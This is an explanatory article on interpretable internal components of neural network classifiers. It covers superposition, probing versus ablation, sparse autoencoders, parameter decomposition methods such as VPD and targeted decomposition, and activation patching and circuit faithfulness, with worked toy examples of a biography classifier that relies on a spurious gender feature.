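# Using interpretable internal components of neural networks for monitoring and intervention

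## What are a classifier's internal components, and what can be done with them?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Image classifiers label photographs by what they show, text classifiers can sort biographies by profession, and AI companies use classifiers to catch dangerous requests to their chat systems. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are built by a training procedure rather than by hand-written rules. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. A network that does well on those examples may still rely on information its developers would not want it to use. For instance, it may infer a person's profession from words that suggest their sex instead of words that describe their work.

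Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers can take a network apart and ask what each part does, or they can start from a concept, such as medical vocabulary, and search for the part that corresponds to it. If either approach identifies a few parts that account for most of a classifier's decision, engineers could write a rule, called a monitor, that checks those parts while the classifier runs and raises an alarm at signs of a problem. They could also alter the parts to correct a known mistake, which is called an intervention.

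### From input to score

A classifier might read a short biography and output "nurse" or "professor". If it is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, it first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a long list of numbers for each. A stack of layers then transforms these lists in sequence. The numbers the network computes for a particular biography are called activations. It computes them using its weights, or parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. A last set of weights turns the final activations into a score, and the classifier outputs "nurse" if the score is above a threshold.

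Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another, so that the numbers at the end of the biography can come to reflect the word "ward" near its beginning. The MLP works on each position separately, and it contains the neurons. A neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe heads and MLPs as writing to a shared running total:

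activations after a layer = activations before it + outputs of its attention heads + output of its MLP

The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final total, so it splits into one contribution from the input and one from every head and MLP, although a rescaling step complicates the calculation. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a single part contributed, but the answer covers only its direct contribution, because a head in an early layer also changes the input to every later layer. Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, in which a neuron (usually called a "unit" in that literature) applies one small template at every position in the picture.

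A component is any internal part that someone can read or change on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head or a feature. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that responds to one describable property of the input. A direction here means a fixed weighted combination of all the numbers in the layer. The strength of a feature φ in activations h is the dot product φ·h, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature make a causal difference to the network's behaviour. The looser definition is more convenient when it is unclear whether the feature makes such a difference.

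A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the network, that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the network's activations alone. They train it on activations from inputs whose property they already know, such as biographies of men and of women.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

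Some neurons represent a single property. For example, researchers have found neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Responding to several unrelated properties in this way is called polysemanticity, and Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads exhibit it too. It makes both monitoring and intervention harder. An alarm on that neuron would go off for dates as well as cities, and switching the neuron off would disturb several unrelated functions.

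The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all five features were usually present, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

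In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and non-neighbouring ones are 144° apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, and the remaining two have readings of −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values and a slightly raised threshold removes the 0.31s, so the network recovers the right answer. If two non-neighbouring features are both active with strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62, which would cause a false alarm for anyone monitoring that direction. The scheme is therefore useful only if such collisions are infrequent. With five independent features, each absent 90% of the time, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs.

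The pentagon also shows how polysemantic neurons arise. Five directions cannot all line up with two axes, so at least one neuron must respond to several features. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for overlapping directions, while frequent or safety-critical features may need directions with less overlap.

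It is less certain how much of this carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Whatever the cause, single neurons are often poor units of analysis. Researchers have therefore turned to other ways of dividing a network, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features, and parameter components, which divide up the weights.

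### Reading a component and changing it

A component that works for monitoring may not work for intervention. Monitoring requires a component whose value is high when a property is present and low when it is absent, while intervention requires one where changing the value would change the classifier's output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the assumption that a classifier relies on any information a probe can detect in it. They used text classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set of nearly 70,000 sentence pairs, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on the trained classifiers still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was barely higher, at 80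 to 83%, for classifiers trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from ready-made word vectors, which carry tense from their own earlier training. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, in classifiers trained on the full data, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%. The researchers did not alter the tense information and observe the effect on the output, so the experiment establishes only that the classifiers had no reason to use tense. That is enough to show that a probe's success is not sufficient evidence that a classifier relies on the information detected.

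Finding out what a classifier relies on requires changing a component and measuring the effect. The standard method is ablation, which replaces the component's activity with a neutral value. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated units in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they set the weights of a unit that responded to beds to zero, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. The unit therefore both tracked beds and helped cause the network's decisions. Removing the five most informative units for a class had a larger effect, cutting accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

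Those numbers settled part of an older dispute. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) had reported that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to its importance, which cast doubt on the value of studying selective units. Zhou and colleagues also found selectivity to be a poor guide to a unit's importance for overall accuracy, but a good guide to its importance for individual classes. The two results differ because damage to a few of the 365 classes barely changes the average. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablating single units can only show what a finished network depends on, not whether the network had to learn selective units, though only the first question matters for repairing an existing classifier.

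Recent work on language models that generate text has found a wider gap between reading a model's internal state and changing its behavior. In the company preprint *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model from Google about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two groups without error. They then shifted the activations along the direction from one group's average to the other's, hoping that the model would decline to answer questions about invented places. Instead, it declined less often and made up more answers. They also found a feature that was active on 88% of the invented cases and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to fifty times did not change the refusal rate. A different direction, which they built by hand from cautious opening words, cut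 made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%.

In the same model, however, a single direction both detected and controlled whether an answer in a data format came wrapped in extra formatting marks. Galeone and colleagues initially hoped that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one would predict which behaviours are easy to change, but found that it does not. So far, the only way to find out is to make the change and measure the result.

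*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between layers in its multimodal models. The layer where a probe reads a property best generally comes after the layer where a change has the most effect. A plausible reason is that the network has little computation left to act on an altered value by the time the information is clearest. A probe can still serve as an alarm. Barez and colleagues argue that probing is adequate for a safety filter, which only needs to detect, but that it cannot support claims about what causes the behaviour.

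### Four people and one formula

An invented classifier, small enough to check by hand, makes the difference concrete. It is a miniature of real classifiers that sort biographies by profession. Let m be 1 if a biography contains medical vocabulary and 0 if not, and let g be 1 if it contains female-associated wording and 0 if not. The classifier computes

score = m + 2g − 1.5

and outputs "nurse" if the score is positive, otherwise "professor". Training could easily produce such a formula from data in which all the nurses are women and all the professors are men, since g then predicts the label perfectly. A property that predicts the label in the training data, although the classifier is not meant to use it, is a spurious feature.

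| Person | m | g | Original score | Score with g set to 0 | Score with g set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | 1.5: nurse | −0.5: professor | 0.5: nurse |
| Male nurse | 1 | 0 | −0.5: professor | −0.5: professor | 0.5: nurse |
| Female professor | 0 | 1 | 0.5: nurse | −1.5: professor | −0.5: professor |
| Male professor | 0 | 0 | −1.5: professor | −1.5: professor | −0.5: professor |

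The original classifier labels the female nurse and the male professor correctly and the other two people incorrectly. The obvious fix is to remove the component g. Zero ablation sets g to zero, which makes the classifier label everyone a professor. Accuracy stays at two out of four, and the female nurse is now mislabeled. Mean ablation sets g to its average across these four people, 0.5, and the classifier then labels all four correctly.

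Both repairs stop the classifier from using g. Their results differ because the threshold of 1.5 was set for a classifier in which g usually raised the score for nurses, and zero is the value g has for men, not a neutral value. Replacing g with a constant c gives a score of m − (1.5 − 2c), so choosing c sets a new threshold for m. Any c between 0.25 and 0.75 works, but an average may fall outside that range. If only one biography in ten contained female-associated wording, the average would be 0.1, and mean ablation would again label everyone "professor".

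An alarm that sounds whenever g is 1 detects female-associated wording perfectly, but it is useless for detecting mistakes, because it sounds for the female nurse, who is labeled correctly, and not for the male nurse, who is labeled incorrectly. This classifier errs exactly when m and g differ, so a monitor for its errors has to read both. If the network also stored a copy of g that no later step used, a probe would read the copy as accurately as the original, but changing the copy would never alter a label.

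In a real classifier, unlike in a two-term formula, developers can't simply see which component matters, what its replacement value should be, or whether anything else contributes. Can they still catch errors by reading a few components, or correct them by changing a few? What can go wrong if they have missed part of the computation? And how much evidence should they have before relying on the components they have found?

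## How can a trained network be split into parts, and what is left over?

Researchers can divide either a network's activations or its weights into parts that a person may be able to describe. Neither division is exact, and each leaves a remainder that the parts do not account for. The remainder still affects the classifier's score, so someone who understands every part but not the remainder can explain only some of the decision.

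### Splitting the activations

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites the activations x of one layer as a weighted sum of a few features and an error:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength on the current input, which is zero or positive. The offset b is the same for all inputs. The SAE computes each strength as fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + aᵢ), where the weights wᵢ and the constant aᵢ are learned in training. There are usually several times more features than numbers in x, but most strengths are zero. The error e is x minus everything else on the right. The equation therefore balances even for a useless SAE, so the test of an SAE is how much it leaves in e.

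Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many inputs:

‖e‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second penalizes each active feature by its strength f times the length of its direction d, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the length factor, training could make the penalty negligible by making every f tiny and every d long.

An invented example shows what the charge does. Suppose a layer of a biography classifier holds three numbers, and an SAE has found three features in it: medical vocabulary, with direction (1, 0, 0); female-associated wording, with direction (0, 0.8, 0.6); and names of universities, with direction (0, 0.6, −0.8). The offset is zero and λ is 0.4. For one biography the activations are (2, 1, 0.5), which is exactly 2 units of the first feature, 1.1 of the second and 0.2 of the third. Here are three ways to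 set the strengths:

| Strengths (medical, female, university) | Squared error | Charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.1, 0.2 | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2, 1.1, 0 | 0.04 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| 1.8, 0.9, 0 | 0.12 | 1.08 | 1.20 |

The perfect reconstruction has the highest loss of the three. The last row has the lowest possible loss. Its reconstruction is (1.8, 0.72, 0.54), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.28, −0.04). The error's squared length is only about 2% of x's, but the error contains 0.2 units of each feature, including everything the layer held about universities, so anyone reading the SAE's output would conclude that the biography mentions none.

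The drop from 2 to 1.8 and from 1.1 to 0.9 is a known side effect of the standard penalty on feature strength, called shrinkage. Barez and colleagues describe three designs that avoid this penalty or limit its effects. Gated SAEs determine whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and leave strengths above it unchanged. Top-k SAEs keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero. With k = 2, the example could match the second row of the table, where the strong features have the right values but the faint university feature is still in the error.

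Much more is left over in real models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized language model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Larger SAEs had a higher share of dead features, which never activated over ten million tokens: about 2% of the one million features in the smallest SAE, 35% of four million in the next and 65% of 34 million in the largest. The largest therefore had roughly 12 million working features. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead features. They also acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computation.

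An SAE describes a layer's activations but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder is a similar network that reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so its features can replace the MLP's computation. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP, while each feature of a cross-layer transcoder helps predict the MLP outputs of several layers. The part left over is the difference between the real and predicted outputs.

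A second gap, harder to measure, is that a transcoder can predict an MLP's output using a different calculation from the one the MLP performs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to translate what a transcoder shows into a precise change to the network's weights, or to predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar data. They instead split the weights into parts.

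### Splitting the weights

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest matrix that does anything at all is a rank-one matrix, written uvᵀ. It measures how far its input points along one direction, v, and writes out another direction, u, multiplied by that measurement. Parameter decomposition expresses each weight matrix as a sum of such pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

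Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces do not reproduce. The pieces are called parameter components here, although the papers call a single rank-one piece a subcomponent and use "parameter component" only for a group of them.

The same matrix can usually be split in many ways. Suppose a layer receives the two properties from the four-person classifier, medical vocabulary m and female-associated wording g, and produces two outputs, a score of m + 2g and a copy of g for a later layer. In one split, the first piece reads m and adds it to the score, and the second reads g and adds 2g to the score and g to the copy. In another, the first piece reads m + 2g and writes it to the score, and the second reads g and writes the copy. Both splits add up to the same matrix. The first split uses two pieces for the female nurse, one each for the male nurse and the female professor, and none for the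 male professor, for a total of four. The second split also uses two for the female professor, for a total of five. A method that minimizes the number of pieces used per input would choose the first split.

That principle underlies Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the earliest of three related methods from an overlapping group of researchers. APD looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why APD was impractical. Each part took as much memory as the entire network, the user had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need, and the method judged a part's importance from gradients, which often poorly predict the effect of removing it.

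Their replacement, SPD, uses rank-one pieces and measures importance by ablation. For each input, small helper networks predict an importance between 0 and 1 for every piece. The training procedure multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, runs the network with these altered weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. The lower a piece's importance, the more this can weaken it, from not at all at 1 to completely at 0. A further penalty pushes the importances towards zero, so a piece keeps a high importance only if weakening it would change the output. SPD found the known mechanisms in every toy network the researchers tried, though it treated the biases (constants added after each matrix) as a single part that is always on.

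The random numbers are there because removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces together is too weak a test. Suppose a hundred pieces have importance 0 on some biography, but fifty of them each add 0.1 to the score and the other fifty each subtract 0.1. Removing all hundred changes nothing. Setting each to a random strength typically moves the score by about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. Removing only the fifty that add to the score lowers it by 5, which shows that the pieces were active but offset one another. Random sampling would almost never pick that combination.

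Adversarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD, searches for that combination. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the random ablations and added a second set, optimised step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importances to reduce the error under both sets. VPD also penalises pieces that matter too often. In some decompositions, a single piece appeared to serve two unrelated computations, one when its input pointed along v and the other when it pointed the opposite way. The penalty encourages training to split such pieces.

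### What VPD found, and what it missed

The researchers applied VPD to a language model they had trained themselves, which has four layers and 67 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They split 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 possible pieces, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and activations into predictions. Only 9,972 pieces ended up in use. On average, 205 of those, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at each position in a text.

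Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. One in the second layer responded to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Pieces of the attention matrices usually extended over several heads. One pair directed attention to the most recent tokens in many heads at once. Removing that pair's query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only a fraction of this mechanism.

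The remainder in each matrix is a delta-component, the Δ in the formula. By construction, the pieces and the delta-components add up exactly to the original weights. VPD assigns every delta-component an importance of zero, which means that the network should work without it, and penalises its size. To test how well the network works without the delta-components, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss on new text, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. They also checked how far through its original training the network had first reached the same loss.

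| What remains of the network | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, no delta-components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each piece at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The original network gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7% (as a geometric mean), and the network in the last row gives it about 5.3%. The 205 or so pieces preserve about as much skill as the network had an eighth of the way through training, because the last small improvements in a language model take most of its training. Most of the loss comes from pieces that VPD identified but counted as unimportant, and little comes from the delta-components.

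The adversarial test is harsher still because it searches for the ablations that do the most damage. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83, where 0 means identical. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. A model that ignored the text and guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is not robust to such long searches, but they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable. With almost 9,800 unimportant pieces at every position, a search could combine negligible individual effects into a large one, so some failure is probably inevitable, though it is unclear how much.

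*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also compares VPD with transcoders. The researchers replaced all four MLPs at once with each method's reconstruction and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. The loss rose less with VPD under all three ways of counting parts. But the comparison favoured VPD because it was trained on the network's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match individual layers. When the researchers matched the training objectives, VPD's advantage disappeared. VPD still held up better than the transcoders when tested on an objective it wasn't trained on.

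VPD differs more clearly from transcoders in feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every training example and explain nothing. With between half and four times its standard capacity, or roughly 19,000 to 156,000 possible pieces, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting pieces active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features used nearly all of them. VPD resists splitting because of the ablations. If it divided one mechanism into ten narrow copies and marked only one as important, the random and adversarial strengths would switch on the other nine, and the output would be far too large.

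The pieces were also about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders, at least when tested by a language model that had to pick the unrelated example out of a set. That result may not extend to larger networks. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied a similar test to a single matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with more than two billion parameters. VPD's pieces scored 0.20, the same as guessing. Pieces from the paper's own method, which ties each piece to a feature in the activations and trains it to reproduce the matrix's output, scored 0.62. Cao and colleagues compared VPD with a method they built, on one matrix per model, so the gap may partly reflect how well they tuned each. However, VPD still did worse when it was also trained to reproduce the matrix's output.

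In exchange, their method drops both VPD's requirement that the pieces add up to the weights and its ablation tests, which had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Cao and colleagues also argue that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, since each of its features reads one direction and writes another, as a rank-one piece does. If so, the two families differ mainly in which tests the parts have to pass.

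### Splitting only the part that handles certain inputs

A full decomposition takes a lot of computation, and a developer who wants to know how a language model sorts biographies may not care how it handles computer code. The simplest shortcut would be to run the decomposition on biographies alone. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, did something similar with GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, using just two sentences about athletes and their sports, and found 96 active pieces. They warn that when the data use so little of a network, the training procedure can create a new, smaller computation in the unused pieces that gives the right answers but was never in the original network.

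In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) identify a related problem. Activations from a narrow set of inputs cover only some of the directions a layer can use, so the data don't determine what a piece should do in the others. A piece that looks right on biographies may do something arbitrary on other inputs.

Their solution, targeted decomposition, trains on two streams of data at once and puts all computation that the target inputs do not use into one catch-all part per matrix. The altered matrix is

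W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ(W − u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ − …)

where each m is a strength between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the catch-all: whatever the pieces leave of the original matrix. On target inputs, an adversarial search chooses m_Δ along with the other strengths, so the pieces have to reproduce the output whether the catch-all is on or off. On all other inputs m_Δ stays at 1, and the catch-all can do most of the work. The penalty on importances applies to both streams. It costs nothing to leave a computation in the catch-all, so anything the target inputs never use ends up there.

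Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on the same four-layer model, targeting CSS, the language that specifies how web pages look. They recovered 1,638 pieces, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. To check the pieces, they ran a model made of those pieces alone. Its outputs diverged from the original model's by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English text, the reduced model mostly predicted "the".

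VPD's delta-components are supposed to be small and dispensable, whereas the catch-all in targeted decomposition is large and necessary for almost everything the network does except the target. A large catch-all is fine for a developer who only wants to explain a classifier's decisions about biographies, as long as the target data include every kind of biography the classifier will be given.

The catch-all may also contain computations that the target inputs do use. If a network has two mechanisms that do the same job, the penalty on importances favours keeping one and discarding the other, because one is enough to reproduce the output. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network that learned to copy a number in two separate places, either of which would have sufficed, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicate pieces. They then looked for hidden duplicates in real models by removing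 a piece from the full network and, separately, from the extracted pieces alone. If the removal matters much less in the full network, something in the remainder is probably compensating. They found preliminary evidence of hidden duplicates in the CSS decomposition, but not in a smaller one based on two lines of Python. The test works only for a minority of pieces, so it cannot show how many duplicates there are. Full decompositions have the same weakness, which would be a serious problem for anybody trying to remove a spurious feature completely.

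### One block of an image classifier

All the weight decompositions so far were of toy networks or networks that generate text. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) applied a method called L3D to part of an image classifier. L3D decomposes gradients instead of weights. For a given image, it picks a second image at random. For each weight, it then calculates how fast the classifier's output would move towards or away from its output for the second image if that weight changed slightly. This gives a list with one number per weight. L3D then looks for a set of directions in weight space, called subnetworks, such that adding a few of them together approximately reproduces the list for any pair of images.

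Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one block from the middle of MobileNet-v3-small, a compact convolutional image classifier, into 100 subnetworks. The reconstruction had an error of 23%, and 40% of the subnetworks were dead. Some of the others responded to certain animal faces, colours, backgrounds or objects, but many were hard to interpret. The researchers also decomposed a block of a language model in the same way. Its error was higher, at 40%, yet most of its subnetworks corresponded to something recognisable, such as a common phrase or a point of grammar. A lower error evidently does not guarantee more understandable parts. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that the image subnetworks detect shapes that are not obvious from whole pictures, and that highlighting the relevant pixels would help.

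In a small network of the kind that arranges five features as a pentagon, L3D found all five correct subnetworks and still had an error of 19%, because the features interfere with one another. So the 23% is not the share of the block's mechanisms that L3D missed. It also isn't comparable with the 35% of variance that an SAE may leave out, because L3D's error is a ratio of lengths, while variance is based on squared lengths. Squaring 23% gives about 5%.

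The results for real networks were preliminary. Chrisman and colleagues used little computing power, hardly tuned the method and chose the block and the number of subnetworks more or less arbitrarily. Because L3D relies on gradients, it describes only the effects of small changes to the weights. Switching a mechanism off entirely is a large change, and the researchers found this was not straightforward even in one of the toy models.

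### Training the network to need less splitting

Barez and colleagues point out that a network's designers can limit superposition. One way is to force most weights to be exactly zero during training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and the remaining weights may be understandable without any decomposition.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this one weight at a time on two weight-sparse language models, one with about 99% of its weights at zero and the other with about 98%. They switched off a single MLP weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write a short rule describing those places. To count as good, a rule had to meet three criteria. Keeping the weight on only where the rule applies had to restore at least 75% of the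 lost performance, keeping it on only where the rule does not apply had to restore at most 25%, and the rule had to cover no more than half of all positions. They then checked each rule on ten new samples of text.

In the sparser model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed reliably, compared with 9.6% in the other sparse model. The figure was 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same architecture as the less sparse one, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another ordinary model. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, roughly a quarter had a rule that passed.

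Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero ones still have no verified description. The parts are the weights themselves, so there is no leftover Δ, and the unexplained part consists of the weights that nobody can describe yet. Some of them may do several things, or may make sense only in combination with others. Sparse training also has to happen from the start, so it can't be used on a classifier that is already in use, and the models studied so far are small.

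### What "fully decomposed" would mean

VPD's requirements, together with the fresh-text test for sparse models, allow a precise definition. A classifier is fully decomposed if:

1. its parts add up to the original network, and removing any remainder leaves every output unchanged;
2. for any input it may receive, someone can name the few parts it needs, and weakening or removing the others in any combination leaves the output unchanged;
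3. each part is simple and has a description that correctly predicts, for new inputs, when the part matters and what it does;
4. the parts cover every step from the input to the score.

In practice, "unchanged" has to mean "changed by less than a stated amount". For a classifier, the natural limit is that the change must not flip a label. None of the language-model results above uses that limit. They are average changes in predicted text, which could be tiny even if a few borderline decisions flip.

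| Method | Do the parts add up to the original? | Does the output survive removing the other parts? | How much of the network does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Only with the error term | Training does not require it | The activations at one point |
| Transcoder | No, it approximates the MLP's output | Training does not require it | MLPs, but not attention |
| VPD | Only with the delta-components | Partly under random removal, not under a long adversarial search | All matrices except those for tokens and predictions |
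| Targeted decomposition | Only with the catch-all | Approximately, and only on the target inputs | The same matrices, for the target inputs |
| L3D | No, it approximates gradients | Training does not require it | One block in each of two real networks |
| Weight-sparse training | Yes, the parts are the weights | Tests so far remove one weight at a time | Verified descriptions for 10 to 15% of nonzero MLP weights |

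Decompositions have come near to meeting the whole definition only in toy networks, where the researchers already knew the mechanisms. Among methods for splitting an existing network, VPD comes closest, but its result is for a model with only four layers.

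## How are the few parts behind a decision picked out?

A decomposition can produce thousands of parts, most of which have nothing to do with a given decision. Researchers could ablate each part in turn to see which ones matter, but this is slow, and the result depends on the neutral value that replaces the part, as the four biographies showed. Researchers looking for circuits therefore often use activation patching, which takes the replacement value from a second, carefully chosen input.

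### Copying a value from one run to another

The researcher picks two inputs that differ in one respect, runs the network on both and records the activations. She then runs the first input again, but overwrites one component's activity with the value it had on the second input. If the output changes, the component carries some of the difference between the two inputs.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers". A language model should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are", so a suitable measure of its output is m = log P(are) − log P(is). The indirect effect of a component a is

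IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to its value on the patch input) − m(clean input)

The clean input is the one the network is running on, and the patch input supplies the replacement value.

In the four-person biography classifier, suppose the clean input is the female nurse and the patch input is the male nurse. Copying g from the patch input changes the score from 1.5 to −0.5, an effect of −2. Copying m has no effect, because both biographies contain medical vocabulary. If the patch input is the female professor instead, m has an effect of −1 and g has none. Any component with the same value on both inputs gets an effect of zero, however much the classifier relies on it. This helps screen out irrelevant computation, but a developer who doesn't suspect that the classifier uses g may never choose a pair that reveals it.

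Some data do not come in natural pairs. Marks and colleagues then set the component to zero instead, which is ordinary zero ablation.

### Estimating all the effects at once

Exact patching needs a separate run of the network for every component. Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a small language model, and placed SAEs at 19 points in it, each with 64 times as many features as the activations had numbers. Patching every feature separately would have taken far too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. The gradient of m with respect to a component is the rate at which m changes when the component's activity changes slightly. Multiplying it by the size of the actual change gives

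IE(a) ≈ (gradient of m at a's clean value) × (a's patch value − a's clean value)

This is called attribution patching. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so the calculation takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, no matter how many components there are.

The approximation assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate from the clean value to the patch value. If m = ReLU(a − 1), and a is 0 on the clean input and 3 on the patch input, the true effect is 2. But the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the researcher would discard a component that matters. If the two inputs swap roles, the true effect is −2 and the estimate is −3. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most features and SAE errors, but too low in the first layer's MLP and in the running total of the early layers. A plausible reason is that an early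 change passes through more non-linear steps before it reaches the output.

Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. The study used ten points. In the example, seven of them lie where the gradient is 1 and three where it is 0, so the estimate becomes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, close to the true effect of 2. The method takes more computation because it needs ten gradients per component and can't process two components together if one feeds into the other. This was feasible in the study because the model was small.

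### Choosing what to keep

The researcher then keeps the components whose estimated effect, positive or negative, is larger than a threshold. Marks and colleagues also treated each SAE's error as a component, so an error with a large effect enters the circuit as a node that nobody can describe.

They scored the connections, or edges, in a similar way. The effect of an upstream component u that passes through a downstream component d is approximately

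(gradient of m with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (change in u)

If some of u's influence on d passes through components in between, the method subtracts that part to avoid counting it twice. A second threshold then determines which edges stay.

The network itself does not determine the right thresholds, so researchers have to choose them. A high threshold gives a circuit small enough for a person to read, but it may discard many weak components whose combined effect is large. Researchers therefore need to test the finished circuit separately.

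### Running the circuit alone, and the network without it

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit C:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average of m for the full network, m(C) is the average with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the average with every component ablated. Marks and colleagues used mean ablation. If the full network scores 5, the circuit 4 and the fully ablated network 1, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. Subtracting m(∅) removes the part of the circuit's score that the network would achieve without information about the particular input.

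The complement test for completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the network running. Ideally the result is 0. If the rest of the network scores 1.4 in the same example, the result is 0.1, so the components outside the circuit can produce little of the behaviour on their own.

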